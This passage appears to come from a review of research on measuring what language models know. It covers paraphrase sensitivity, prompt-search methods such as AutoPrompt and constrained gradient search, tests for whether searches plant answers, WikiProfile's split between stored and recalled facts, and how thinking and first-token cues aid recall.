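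SimpleQA is the closest of the six to a test of stored facts. Its 88% can hide a good deal of instability among the facts a model can produce, because a question also counts as unchanged if the model gets it wrong every time. Faghih and colleagues measured GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on SimpleQA at 15.7%, so if the 50 questions were typical, the model would have answered about eight correctly under an average template. Six questions had mixed results, which means that between 44% and 71% of the facts it ever got right depended on the template. This is a rough estimate from a very small sample.

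All these figures are imprecise because the sample is small. Six changes in 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 5% to 24%, and 24 in 50 with a rate of about 34% to 62%.

Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on original and reworded SimpleQA questions. Its accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when they took the most common result across all wordings of each question. Although the two scores were nearly equal, the original result and the most common result differed on 13.9% of the questions.

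Some of these disagreements involve a third label, which the grader gave to questions the model did not attempt. GPT-4.1 received more than one label on 29.7% of the questions. On 24.2%, as reported earlier, it was right under some wordings and not others. The remaining 5.5% switched only between a wrong answer and no answer, which reflects how readily the model guesses. This distinction matters more for weak models. Qwen3 1.7B received more than one label on 47% of the SimpleQA questions but answered only about 1% correctly, so most of its instability did not involve facts it could produce.

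### What is known about recent models

For models from 2024 and 2025, overall accuracy usually changes little between reasonable wordings when the grading is sound. The three main sources agree on this, although Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and format, Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings, and Faghih and colleagues tested sets of paraphrases. On Faghih and colleagues' two factual benchmarks, all 13 models had an average accuracy across the wordings within four percentage points of their accuracy on the original wording. The large swings reported in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how much a newer model's score will change, especially if those results came from scoring option probabilities or requiring an exact match.

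Individual answers can also change while the overall score stays the same. About a quarter of the facts were phrasing-sensitive for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Few paraphrases failed the human check described earlier, so poor paraphrases are unlikely to explain most of that sensitivity.

These studies give no comparable count for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro, the newest models tested. The count might be lower for them, because in the Qwen3 family, larger models and models that used thinking changed their answers less often. But part of such a trend follows from higher accuracy alone. A model with 95% accuracy under each of two wordings can be right under one and wrong under the other for at most 10% of the facts, while a model with 50% accuracy could do so for all of them. A fair comparison between models would therefore report these disagreements as a share of the facts each model gets right under at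 least one wording.

WikiProfile already has the data to estimate how much knowledge depends on which of its two phrasings is used. It has eight replies per fact for each phrasing, so researchers could count the facts a model gets right under only one. To estimate how many facts would differ by chance, they could split the replies to a single phrasing into two halves and count the facts the model gets right in only one half.

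## Searching for a wording that draws out the answer

If one successful wording is enough to place a fact inside a model's knowledge boundary, benchmark designers can search for one rather than test only a fixed set of paraphrases. But the search can also find a prompt that leads the model to the correct answer when it doesn't know the fact.

### One better template per relation

The first searches looked for a better template for each relation, such as a person's religion or a product's maker. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, collected candidate templates by taking the words that connect a subject and its answer in Wikipedia sentences, and by translating existing templates into German and back. They ranked the candidates on a separate set of facts and tested the best ones on LAMA. On BERT-base, the best single templates raised accuracy from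 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of many templates raised it to 39.6%. Accuracy was 52.6% when a fact counted as correct if any template produced the answer.

Some of the gains came from replacing stiff wording. Changing "is affiliated with the … religion" to "who converted to" added 60 percentage points on that relation. In other cases, the new wording mostly made a wrong answer less likely. For "DirectX is developed by", BERT gave Intel a probability of about 35% and the right answer, Microsoft, 11%. With "DirectX is created by", Intel fell to 10% and Microsoft came first, still at 11%. If a correct answer needed a probability of at least 50%, the model would fail with both wordings.

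Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that a template be readable. They placed five or seven arbitrary tokens between the subject and the blank, then replaced them one at a time with tokens that made the right answers more likely on up to 1,000 training facts per relation. They chose the replacements using gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The template for the genre of music a person plays became "fireplacemade antique son alto". Accuracy on LAMA rose to 43.3%, and Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT held more facts than earlier estimates had suggested.

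To keep templates from giving away the answers, AutoPrompt used training facts that did not overlap with the test facts, and barred templates from containing proper nouns or any answer from the training facts. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that these precautions were not enough, because a template can still make the model favor common answers. The AutoPrompt template for the position a person held contains the word "consecrated", and it made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

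Zhong and colleagues also built a stronger search, OptiPrompt, which can use any list of numbers in place of a token. It reached 48.6% on LAMA, but it also found prompts that produced some correct answers from a copy of BERT with random parameters, which held no facts. To see how much of the improvement came from patterns in the training facts, they split LAMA into easy facts, which simple models could predict from those patterns alone, and hard facts, which those models could not.

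| Templates | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's own | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt gained 27 points on the easy facts and only 2 on the hard ones, so most of the knowledge it seemed to find could have come from the training facts. OptiPrompt's gain of 9 points on the hard facts is better evidence of stored knowledge, although Zhong and colleagues warn that subtler patterns might predict some of those facts too.

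### A search that tries to keep the meaning

Yin and colleagues search for a separate wording for each fact, starting from the question itself. They set four requirements for such a search:

- Universality: it should work on most current models, whatever their size or design.
- Truthfulness: the new prompt must mean the same as the original question, with the same subject and relation.
- Robustness: it should tend not to find successful prompts for facts the model lacks.
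- Optimality: it should find as many of the phrasing-sensitive facts as possible.

Robustness and optimality conflict. An unrestricted search would find a prompt that produces the correct answer for nearly every fact, including facts absent from the model.

Their algorithm, projected gradient descent with constraints, relies on the way a model reads text. It converts each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a search can adjust these numbers gradually even though it cannot adjust a word gradually. The steps are:

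1. Take one listed wording of the question and convert its tokens into embeddings.
2. Run the model and compute a loss, a number that is lower when the correct answer is likelier and the prompt is closer to the original in meaning.
3. Move the embeddings a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
4. Wherever an embedding has come close enough to that of a real token, replace it with that token.
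5. Repeat for 25 rounds, then do the same from every other listed wording.

The fact counts as inside the boundary if any of these searches produces an accepted answer. The loss is:

Φ(X) = L(X, A) + λ₁R(X, Q) + λ₂δ(X)

X is the current prompt, Q the original question and A the set of accepted answers. The three terms are:

- L(X, A) = −log P(a | X), where a is whichever accepted answer is likeliest. The answer may come anywhere in the reply, which leaves the model room to write a few words first.
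- R(X, Q) = ‖h(X) − h(Q)‖, the distance between the model's internal states after reading the new prompt and the original question. This is the penalty for drift in meaning.
- δ(X) = the sum, over all positions in the prompt, of the distance from the embedding to the nearest real token. This keeps the search near prompts that can be written in words.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts. The penalty on meaning discourages drift, but a rewording that changes the meaning can still lower the total loss. For example, if a rewording raises the probability of the answer from 10% to 60%, L falls by 1.8 (with natural logarithms), so the total loss falls as long as the weighted penalties rise by less than 1.8 in total. The measure of meaning also comes from the model under test, so the penalty will be small if a weak model barely detects the change in meaning.

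### What the search found

Yin and colleagues tested four models released between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2 (774 million parameters) to Llama 2 (7 billion). The table shows the share of ParaRel facts for which each method drew out the answer.

| Model | One random wording | Any listed paraphrase | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9.3% | 18.2% | 47.7% |
| GPT-J | 23.2% | 40.8% | 56.0% |
| Vicuna | 34.2% | 55.0% | 69.6% |
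| Llama 2 | 34.4% | 54.8% | 71.4% |

For Llama 2, 45% of the facts appear absent after trying every listed paraphrase, and 29% still do after the search. On KAssess, the figures are 50% and 30%. If the new successes are genuine, a benchmark using a fixed list of paraphrases greatly overstates how much knowledge a model lacks.

Much of the same gain was available without a search. When Yin and colleagues put four solved examples of similar facts before each listed paraphrase, Llama 2 answered 67.0% of the ParaRel facts with at least one paraphrase, and Vicuna answered 69.7%, the same as with the search. The search had a clearer advantage on KAssess, where Llama 2 answered 69.8% of the facts with the search and 50.8% with the examples.

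The results for GPT-2 are harder to believe. The search raised its score by 30 points over the listed paraphrases, far more than for any stronger model. Yin and colleagues also ran the search on 30 subjects from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, with the answer options removed. It succeeded on 29% of the questions about human ageing with GPT-2, but only 5% with Llama 2. Unless these figures contain a misprint, the search probably drew something other than knowledge from the weaker model.

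### Can the search plant the answer?

The main objection to these results is that the search uses the correct answer to choose the prompt, so it could find a prompt that produces the answer whether or not the model holds the fact. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) showed how strongly an unconstrained search can steer a model's output. They searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before a Wikipedia passage, would make a target token the model's most likely next one. When the target was among the 75 tokens that each model already rated most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. Adding four tokens or fewer was sometimes enough to make one of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely.

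Yin and colleagues tested whether the search plants answers by giving it false ones to draw out. They used CounterFact, a dataset of about 22,000 altered facts, including the claim that Adobe created IBM Connections. A model cannot know this because it is false, so a search that draws out "Adobe" has either planted the answer or matched it by chance. They compared their constrained search with a version of AutoPrompt that added five tokens to the question.

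| Model | Any listed paraphrase | Constrained search | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.0% | 2.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-J | 3.8% | 4.8% | 85.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.4% | 3.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 2 | 3.3% | 3.4% | 88.4% |

AutoPrompt got Llama 2 to give the false answer in 88% of cases, while the constrained search did so in 3.4%, hardly more than ordinary paraphrases. This is strong evidence that the penalties prevent the crudest kind of planting. However, the 88% is not a fair estimate of the errors in the original AutoPrompt results, because Shin and colleagues fitted one template to a whole relation and tested it on other facts.

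The control is weaker evidence about subtle planting, because a false answer is harder to plant than a true one. The name "IBM Connections" suggests IBM, and a prompt that led to Adobe would have to overcome this, probably by changing the meaning so much that the penalty stopped it. When the model lacks a true fact, there is no strong competing answer to overcome, and a mild hint may be enough. Yin and colleagues ran a second control on invented organisms, which no model can have learned about, and the search never succeeded. But the answer in their printed example is an animal's exact body length, 8.1 cm, which is very hard to hint at or guess. A closer test would use true facts that became known only after the model's training, with answers as easy to guess as those in ParaRel.

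Three students compared prompts found by the search with the original questions for 200 ParaRel samples. They judged that the meaning was preserved in 80.5% of cases for GPT-2, 83.3% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-J and 86.2% for Vicuna. Their instructions allowed ungrammatical text and even gibberish, provided that both versions could be used to ask about the same knowledge. Agreement between the students was fair to good (Fleiss' κ of 0.64).

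Even by this lenient standard, about one in six of the prompts for Llama 2 changed the meaning. The search gained 17 percentage points over the listed paraphrases, and the altered prompts could account for most or all of that gain if they were concentrated among the newly found facts. They were probably spread more widely, but researchers would have to check the prompts for those facts separately to find out.

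### A rephrasing or a hint?

One of the successful examples Yin and colleagues give is a prompt about woad (*Isatis tinctoria*). The original prompt was "Isatis tinctoria is a source of", and the expected answer was indigo. After the search changed the prompt to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", the model answered correctly. Yin and colleagues present this as a case of leaving the model room to reason.

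The new prompt has some merit because the original is vague. A plant can be a source of food, income or medicine, so a model with extensive knowledge of woad might complete the sentence another way. Adding "natural dye" specifies the kind of answer wanted, just as "in which city" does in a question about a birthplace. The two prompts also have the same correct answer.

But the new prompt states that the plant yields a dye, which is a large part of the fact being tested. It also narrows the possible answers to a short list of dyes, and indigo is among the best known. A model whose training data never included the name *Isatis tinctoria* could answer correctly. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model associates natural dyes with indigo, but only weak evidence that it associates this plant with indigo.

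The example shows that a search should accept a rewording only if it keeps the same correct answer and adds no information to the original question. Changing the subject is a useful check, as it was with the Boardwalk question. If the model still answers "indigo" for a different plant, the answer came from the words "natural dye". *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), an older study of LAMA, similarly concluded that adding context to a prompt helped models mainly because the context leaked the answer, openly or by implication.

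A search can also improve a prompt without leaking the answer. In another published example, the search replaced only the opening "The" with the marker that starts a text, which gives no hint of the answer, and the model then named Australia as the country that contains the Australian Capital Territory. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) also notes that a paraphrase may work better because it is closer to the training text, which would be a legitimate reason for success. The survey calls for searches that produce prompts people can interpret, since nobody can tell whether a string of unrelated tokens contains a hint.

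### How repeated tries inflate success

Lucky guesses can also inflate a search's results, even if no prompt contains a hint. If each independent try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Trying many wordings can count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a model knows 600 of 1,000 facts and, for each of the other 400, has an independent 5% chance of guessing correctly with each wording. With 20 wordings per fact, it would guess correctly at least once for 64% of those 400, or about 257 facts. If one correct answer is enough to count a fact as known, the model's score would be 86% instead of 60%.

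*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) describes the same effect in tests of mathematical reasoning that count a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. On one test set with only 30 different answers, a model solved every problem when it had 8,192 attempts at each. With enough attempts, a model that has any chance of solving each problem will get a perfect score.

Ordinary paraphrases are not fully independent tries, so they will usually inflate the score less than independent tries would. A search guided by the answer can succeed far more often than the same number of random tries, because each step makes the answer more likely.

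Requiring more than one correct answer reduces the problem of lucky guesses. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each try will get at least four of 20 independent tries right only 1.6% of the time. But requiring four correct answers also discards facts the model knows but gives in response to only one to three of the wordings, which are the facts a search is meant to find. For these, researchers could test small variations of the wording that worked. If the model has stored the fact, it should often answer these correctly too, which is unlikely if it was guessing.

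### Searching without the model's weights

Gradient searches need the model's weights, so outsiders can run them on open-weight models but not on the leading commercial ones. This limits the universality that Yin and colleagues asked for. Searches that use only a model's replies avoid this limit, and they can also avoid planting the correct answer if they use it only for grading.

The simplest method is to write many paraphrases and try them all. The prompt template in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* (2026) has a model write 100 paraphrases of a question by default. The model may not use the answer, remembered facts or any source but the question, and each paraphrase must keep the "exact answer target and its breadth". This last rule would exclude the wording "the natural dye", because it narrows what counts as an answer.

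Faghih and colleagues enforce a similar standard by filtering paraphrases. They discard any that share 80% or more of their words with the original question, then have one model judge whether the two questions ask for the same information and another check that each implies the other. The implication check should also catch the woad prompt, since "a source of" does not imply "a source of the natural dye". They found that when models paraphrased the question themselves, they could recover some of the facts they had missed. This search needs neither access to the model's weights nor the answer. It is less efficient than a gradient search and will miss unusual wordings, but its successes are easier to trust.

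Two methods from 2026 search for facts instead of wordings. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to find questions on either side of a model's knowledge boundary. One model writes a question, the model under test replies, and the program measures the entropy of the reply, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The reward is the change in entropy from the previous reply, which encourages the program to move between questions the model answers confidently and questions it does not. The method needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights. Wang and Lu class replies with an entropy of 40 or less as inside the boundary and those with 170 or more as outside. In tests on three small models, about 80% of more than 2,000 replies fell into one of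 these two groups.

These classes do not match stable and absent knowledge. Low entropy shows confidence, and a model can be confidently wrong. Wang and Lu class a question about which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War" as inside the boundary, although Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties. The questions outside the boundary include "Are there limits to human creativity?", which has no correct answer. Answer length probably affects the scores too. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy of a single token cannot exceed about 17 bits, so values near 200 must be totals over many tokens, and a long essay will score higher than a short name. Entropy did separate answerable from unanswerable questions better overall than seven other measures on three existing datasets, so it is a useful sign of uncertainty. But the method never rewords a question, so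 it cannot show whether a model's recall of a fact depends on phrasing.

The methods in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) need only the text of a model's replies. The best one has the model divide a topic into subtopics, divide those again, and list everything it can about each of the smallest ones. A pipeline then merges duplicates and removes empty statements, and the search stops when few new statements appear or after 15 turns. Larger Llama 3.1 models produced more distinct statements than smaller ones. Because no one chooses the facts in advance, the search has no target answer that it could slip into a prompt, but someone still has to check that the statements are true. The stated grounds for rejecting a statement are that it is generic, incomplete or merely a comment, so a specific but false statement could pass.

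Yang and colleagues define the resulting boundary as what a fixed procedure can extract, and accept that another procedure would produce a different one. A fact missing from the lists may be one the model lacks, or one it would have given immediately if asked.

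## Facts that are stored but not recalled

Besides searching for a better wording, researchers can look for facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall by showing it the text it probably learned them from. Calderon and colleagues do this in WikiProfile, a benchmark they introduced in February 2026. If a model can complete the original sentence but can't answer questions about the fact, they conclude that the model has stored it but fails to recall it. By this measure, the strongest models store nearly all the facts in the benchmark, but fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answer without thinking first.

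### Ten questions about one fact

WikiProfile has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. Each fact links a subject, which the text names first, to an object, which it names later. In the Love and Money example, the subject is the band and the object is its bassist, Bobby Paterson. Ten tasks test this fact:

| Task | What the model sees | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The article up to the word "bassist", just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
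| Contextual question | The same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Two direct questions | Only a question asking which bassist formed the band with three former members of Friends Again | Bobby Paterson |
| Two reverse questions | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with them | Love and Money |
| Four multiple-choice questions | Each direct and reverse question with four options | As above |

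The first two tasks measure encoding. Their text gives the band's home city and the other founders' names, but not Paterson's. The contextual question is included because a model trained as an assistant may complete an unfinished sentence sensibly without mentioning the bassist.

As in the phrasing test, a model passes a task if most of its gradable replies are right. Calderon and colleagues then apply two rules:

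- A fact is encoded if the model passes at least one of the two tasks that show the source text, with thinking switched off.
- A fact is known if the model passes all four closed-book questions.

Encoding requires only one success because reproducing the fact in any such context suggests that the model has stored it. Knowledge requires four because a model that knows a fact should be able to give it in any phrasing and in either direction. The multiple-choice questions measure recognition separately and count towards neither rule.

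Suppose a model without thinking names the bassist, Paterson, in 3 of 8 completions, 7 of 8 replies to the contextual question and 6 of 8 replies to each direct question. It names Love and Money in only 2 of 8 replies to one reverse question and 1 of 8 to the other. The fact is encoded but not known. If the model passes all four closed-book questions with thinking, then it needs thinking to recall the fact. If it still fails one reverse question, WikiProfile records a recall failure, even though the model reliably names Paterson.

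A reverse question has a different correct answer from a direct one, so the two are not equivalent wordings as defined so far. A fact that a model can give in only one direction may be stable across phrasings and still not count as known.

### Five profiles

The two rules, applied with and without thinking, sort facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the 13 models.

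| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Not required | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 10.4 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
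| Encoding failure | No | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 56.7 |

A sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but fails both encoding tasks, made up less than 0.5% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute it to chance or grading errors and leave it out.

GPT-5 encoded 95.3% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98.1%. Three-quarters of the facts that GPT-5 missed even with thinking were recall failures. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, the share was only a third, because it had not encoded most of the facts it missed.

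All 13 models date from 2025, and a summary Calderon and colleagues published in August 2026 adds no later ones. Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5.2 encoded 92.1% of the facts and directly recalled 56.6%, both lower than GPT-5's figures.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall. In the Gemma 3 family, recall failures rose from 13% of all facts at 1 billion parameters to 33% at 12 billion, and were still 32% at 27 billion. But larger models also encode more facts that they could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that were recalled directly rose from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47% across the four sizes. So size did improve recall in this family, although more than half of the largest model's encoded facts could be recalled only with thinking or could not be recalled at all.

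### Rare facts

Models have long done worse on rare facts, and researchers have usually blamed limited capacity. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Among encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. All of the 13 models except the three smallest Gemma 3 models had a much larger gap in recall than in encoding.

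For Gemini 3 Pro, about 35 of every 100 rare facts were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5 or 6 were not encoded, so recall accounts for more of the errors. But when encoding rates are near 100%, the gap between rare and popular facts is small in percentage points even if the relative difference is large. The share of facts not encoded was 11 times as high for rare facts as for popular ones (5.5% against 0.5%), while the share of encoded facts the model could not directly recall was 2.4 times as high (36.7% against 15.4%). Rarity still strongly affects whether a fact is encoded, even if few facts in this benchmark are rare enough for it to matter.

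*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) also supports the capacity explanation. It tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that recall quality follows an S-shaped curve that depends on model size and how often the topic appears in the training data. The curve explained about 60% of the variation across 16 models. On the rarest topics, models invented references that followed a standard pattern. The paper's explanation is that a model has to compress unevenly covered knowledge into limited space.

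Because that analysis is based on recall, it cannot show whether a missing reference was never stored or was stored but is hard to retrieve. Both accounts could be right if models store some facts more strongly than others. A model might then be able to use a weakly stored fact to complete a familiar paragraph, but not to answer a question asked without that paragraph.

### Reversed questions

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) attributes the reversal curse to left-to-right training. A sentence that names the band Love and Money before its bassist, Bobby Paterson, teaches the model to predict the bassist from the band, but doesn't directly teach it the reverse. The paper describes an earlier proof that, in a simplified one-layer model, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 while the probability of the reverse answer never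 rises above that of a random guess.

Large models trained on ordinary text do far better than that, perhaps partly because other documents mention the same two names in the opposite order. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. Twelve of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones.

The difference disappeared when the questions were multiple choice. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Random guessing does not explain this, since a model guessing among four options would get more than half of eight replies right only about 3% of the time. Calderon and colleagues argue that a model without the link from bassist to band should fail the reverse question in any format. They conclude that models hold the association in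 both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the options can turn a reverse question into a direct one. For the question "Which band was formed by Bobby Paterson with three guys from Friends Again?", the options are Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Given the option "Love and Money", a model can check whether the link it learned from band to bassist leads to Paterson. It can also rule out Friends Again, which the question mentions as a different band. It could therefore answer correctly without any stored link from Paterson to the band.

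WikiProfile also has no encoding task for the reverse direction. Calderon and colleagues left it out because the source text often contains the answer, frequently as the page title. So when a model fails a reverse question about an encoded fact, the benchmark shows only that the model stores the forward link.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found little sign that the forward and reverse directions share one stored fact. They studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and making the model fill them in. The methods worked only when the training also made the model predict the first-named item. Measurements of the models' internal states were consistent with separate entries for the two directions. If the same is true of ordinary left-to-right models, some of the failures that WikiProfile classifies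 as recall failures are gaps in storage, because the model never formed the reverse entry.

### Recognition needs less training than recall

The gap between recognising and recalling an answer also appears when questions are not reversed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a made-up disease, using ten training sentences for each fact. During training, they tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could judge a proposed cure right or wrong. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they could produce them, and for a time some judged well above chance while producing almost no correct answers.

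When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This supports Kaplan and colleagues' point that training can damage recall of a fact without erasing it. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training a model for a specialist field lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The tests cover different facts, though, so this comparison alone can't show that the model still recognised the answers it had stopped giving.

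Models can recognize a fact before they can recall it, which also suggests that recognition is the easier test. A model that has seen a fact a few times may have learned enough to prefer the right option but not enough to produce it unaided. Recognition can also be indiscriminate. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models with a new answer to each question, the models produced the new answer but judged both the old and new answers correct.

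Leading commercial models show the same stages. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For the least-covered events, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answers. With more coverage they could recognise the answers but not produce them, and with still more they could do both. They never fully reached this last stage for lottery numbers from any year.

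Recognition and recall may not draw on the same stored information. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed 230 facts through training and tested each with several tasks. A model that had learned a fact for one task often failed another task that tested the same fact, and the parameters that supported the fact differed between tasks. A correct multiple-choice answer may therefore be poor evidence that the model has stored the fact in a form it can use to answer an open question.

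### What thinking recovers

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. It helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 21.4 points to 12.5. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed that gap from 9 points to 2.

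These questions are about single facts, so it isn't obvious why thinking would help. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

Calderon and colleagues tested the first explanation, more varied guessing, by measuring how consistently the models were right. If thinking made a model's guesses more varied, it could raise the number of correct replies to a question from zero out of eight to two. It could not easily raise the number from three to seven, because a model that spreads its guesses more widely settles on the right answer less often. For each model, they estimated the share of questions on which at least a given fraction of the replies would be right, and then raised that fraction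 step by step.

In models trained to think, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, thinking increased the share of questions that reached each level of correct replies, including the highest, so luck cannot be the main explanation for their gains. The three larger Gemma 3 models have no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step. In these models, the prompting increased the share of questions with at least a few correct replies but reduced the share with nearly all replies correct, so the extra correct answers may well come from variety in the replies.

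It is harder to tell whether thinking helps a model recall a fact or infer it. Calderon and colleagues reason that if thinking helps with recall, it should help only with facts the model has stored. The profiles fit this prediction. Thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but did not directly know, and 17% of the facts it had not encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 58% and 16%. They also argue that inference is an unnecessarily complicated explanation, because their questions take only one step to answer.

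They acknowledge that inference would produce part of the same difference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would reason from. Another reason for caution is that the facts counted as not encoded are those the model missed even with the source text in front of it. They are therefore the hardest facts in the benchmark, and thinking would probably help least with them whatever the explanation. There are also few of them, about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro.

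Models may combine retrieval and reasoning to answer reverse questions. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model could list Manchester bands while thinking and recall where each first played. It would reach Oasis through the forward link from band to venue, without needing the reverse link. That would explain why thinking nearly closes the gap between the two directions, but it would also mean that thinking compensates for missing links as well as recovering stored ones.

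### Extra computation and related facts

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied how thinking helps language models answer simple factual questions. They took three models in which thinking can be switched on and off, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question from SimpleQA Verified and EntityQuestions. The advantage of thinking persisted, and often widened, as the number of tries grew. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, the advantage should have shrunk, because a model without thinking would eventually produce the same answers. With many tries, thinking nearly doubled the share of SimpleQA Verified questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once.

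Thinking did not help more on questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning than on the rest, which suggests that it did more than break questions into parts. Some of the gain could still come from a wider range of guesses over 100 tries. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing EntityQuestions relations with many possible answers.

Gekhman and colleagues then tested what in the thinking text made the difference, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They first replaced the text with the meaningless sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a single try still rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered and not just the switch to thinking mode. They conclude that the model uses the additional tokens to do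 more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then declined.

Filler never matched real thinking across the full range of tries, so the content must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any statement that linked the answer to the question, and gave the remaining list to the model with thinking switched off. The list helped considerably more than filler of similar length and recovered most of the gain from thinking. They call this effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, in which thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

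Their example is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. The model answered Jitari Malla without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With thinking off, it also answered correctly when given the list without the statement that identified the tenth king. When given filler of the same length in place of the list, it named the seventh king. The list clearly helped, but counting through nine kings to reach the tenth is also a way of working out the answer, so this example separates recall from reasoning less cleanly than a question about a birthplace would.

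Priming can also mislead, because the model generates the facts itself and they may be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were correct when all the checked facts in the thinking text were true, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains much of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

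Training can improve this kind of recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that they do not produce their best reasoning on factual questions by default. Reinforcement learning improved their recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to direct answers and found that it could make a model reliably give correct answers it had rarely given before, without adding new facts. The method works only if the model produces the right answer at least occasionally, since otherwise there is nothing to reward.

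### A one-token cue

A hint much shorter than a paragraph can also bring out an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (October 2026) gave models only the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They compare this with giving a person the first sound of a word on the tip of their tongue. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Their main results use only answers of at least two tokens, so that the cue is never the whole answer.

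The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on three sets of English questions. The share was 40–50% in all but the three weakest models, so although larger models made fewer errors, the cue corrected a similar proportion of them. A random token lowered accuracy, as did a plausible but wrong first token in checks on Llama 3.1.

A cue that gives the model the correct first token of an answer also gives it information. If the token is "Bobby", the model has to supply only a surname, and it can no longer answer James Grant. Sok and colleagues therefore don't treat an error corrected by the cue as proof that the model had stored the fact. They call such errors cue-recoverable and test them in two further ways. The model could also answer most of these questions without a cue, when it sampled its own reasoning. And when the correct first token was not among a model's leading candidates,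 the model continued it more confidently than an equally likely wrong first token for the same type of answer. This second comparison is good evidence of stored information, because both tokens narrow down the answer but only one is correct.

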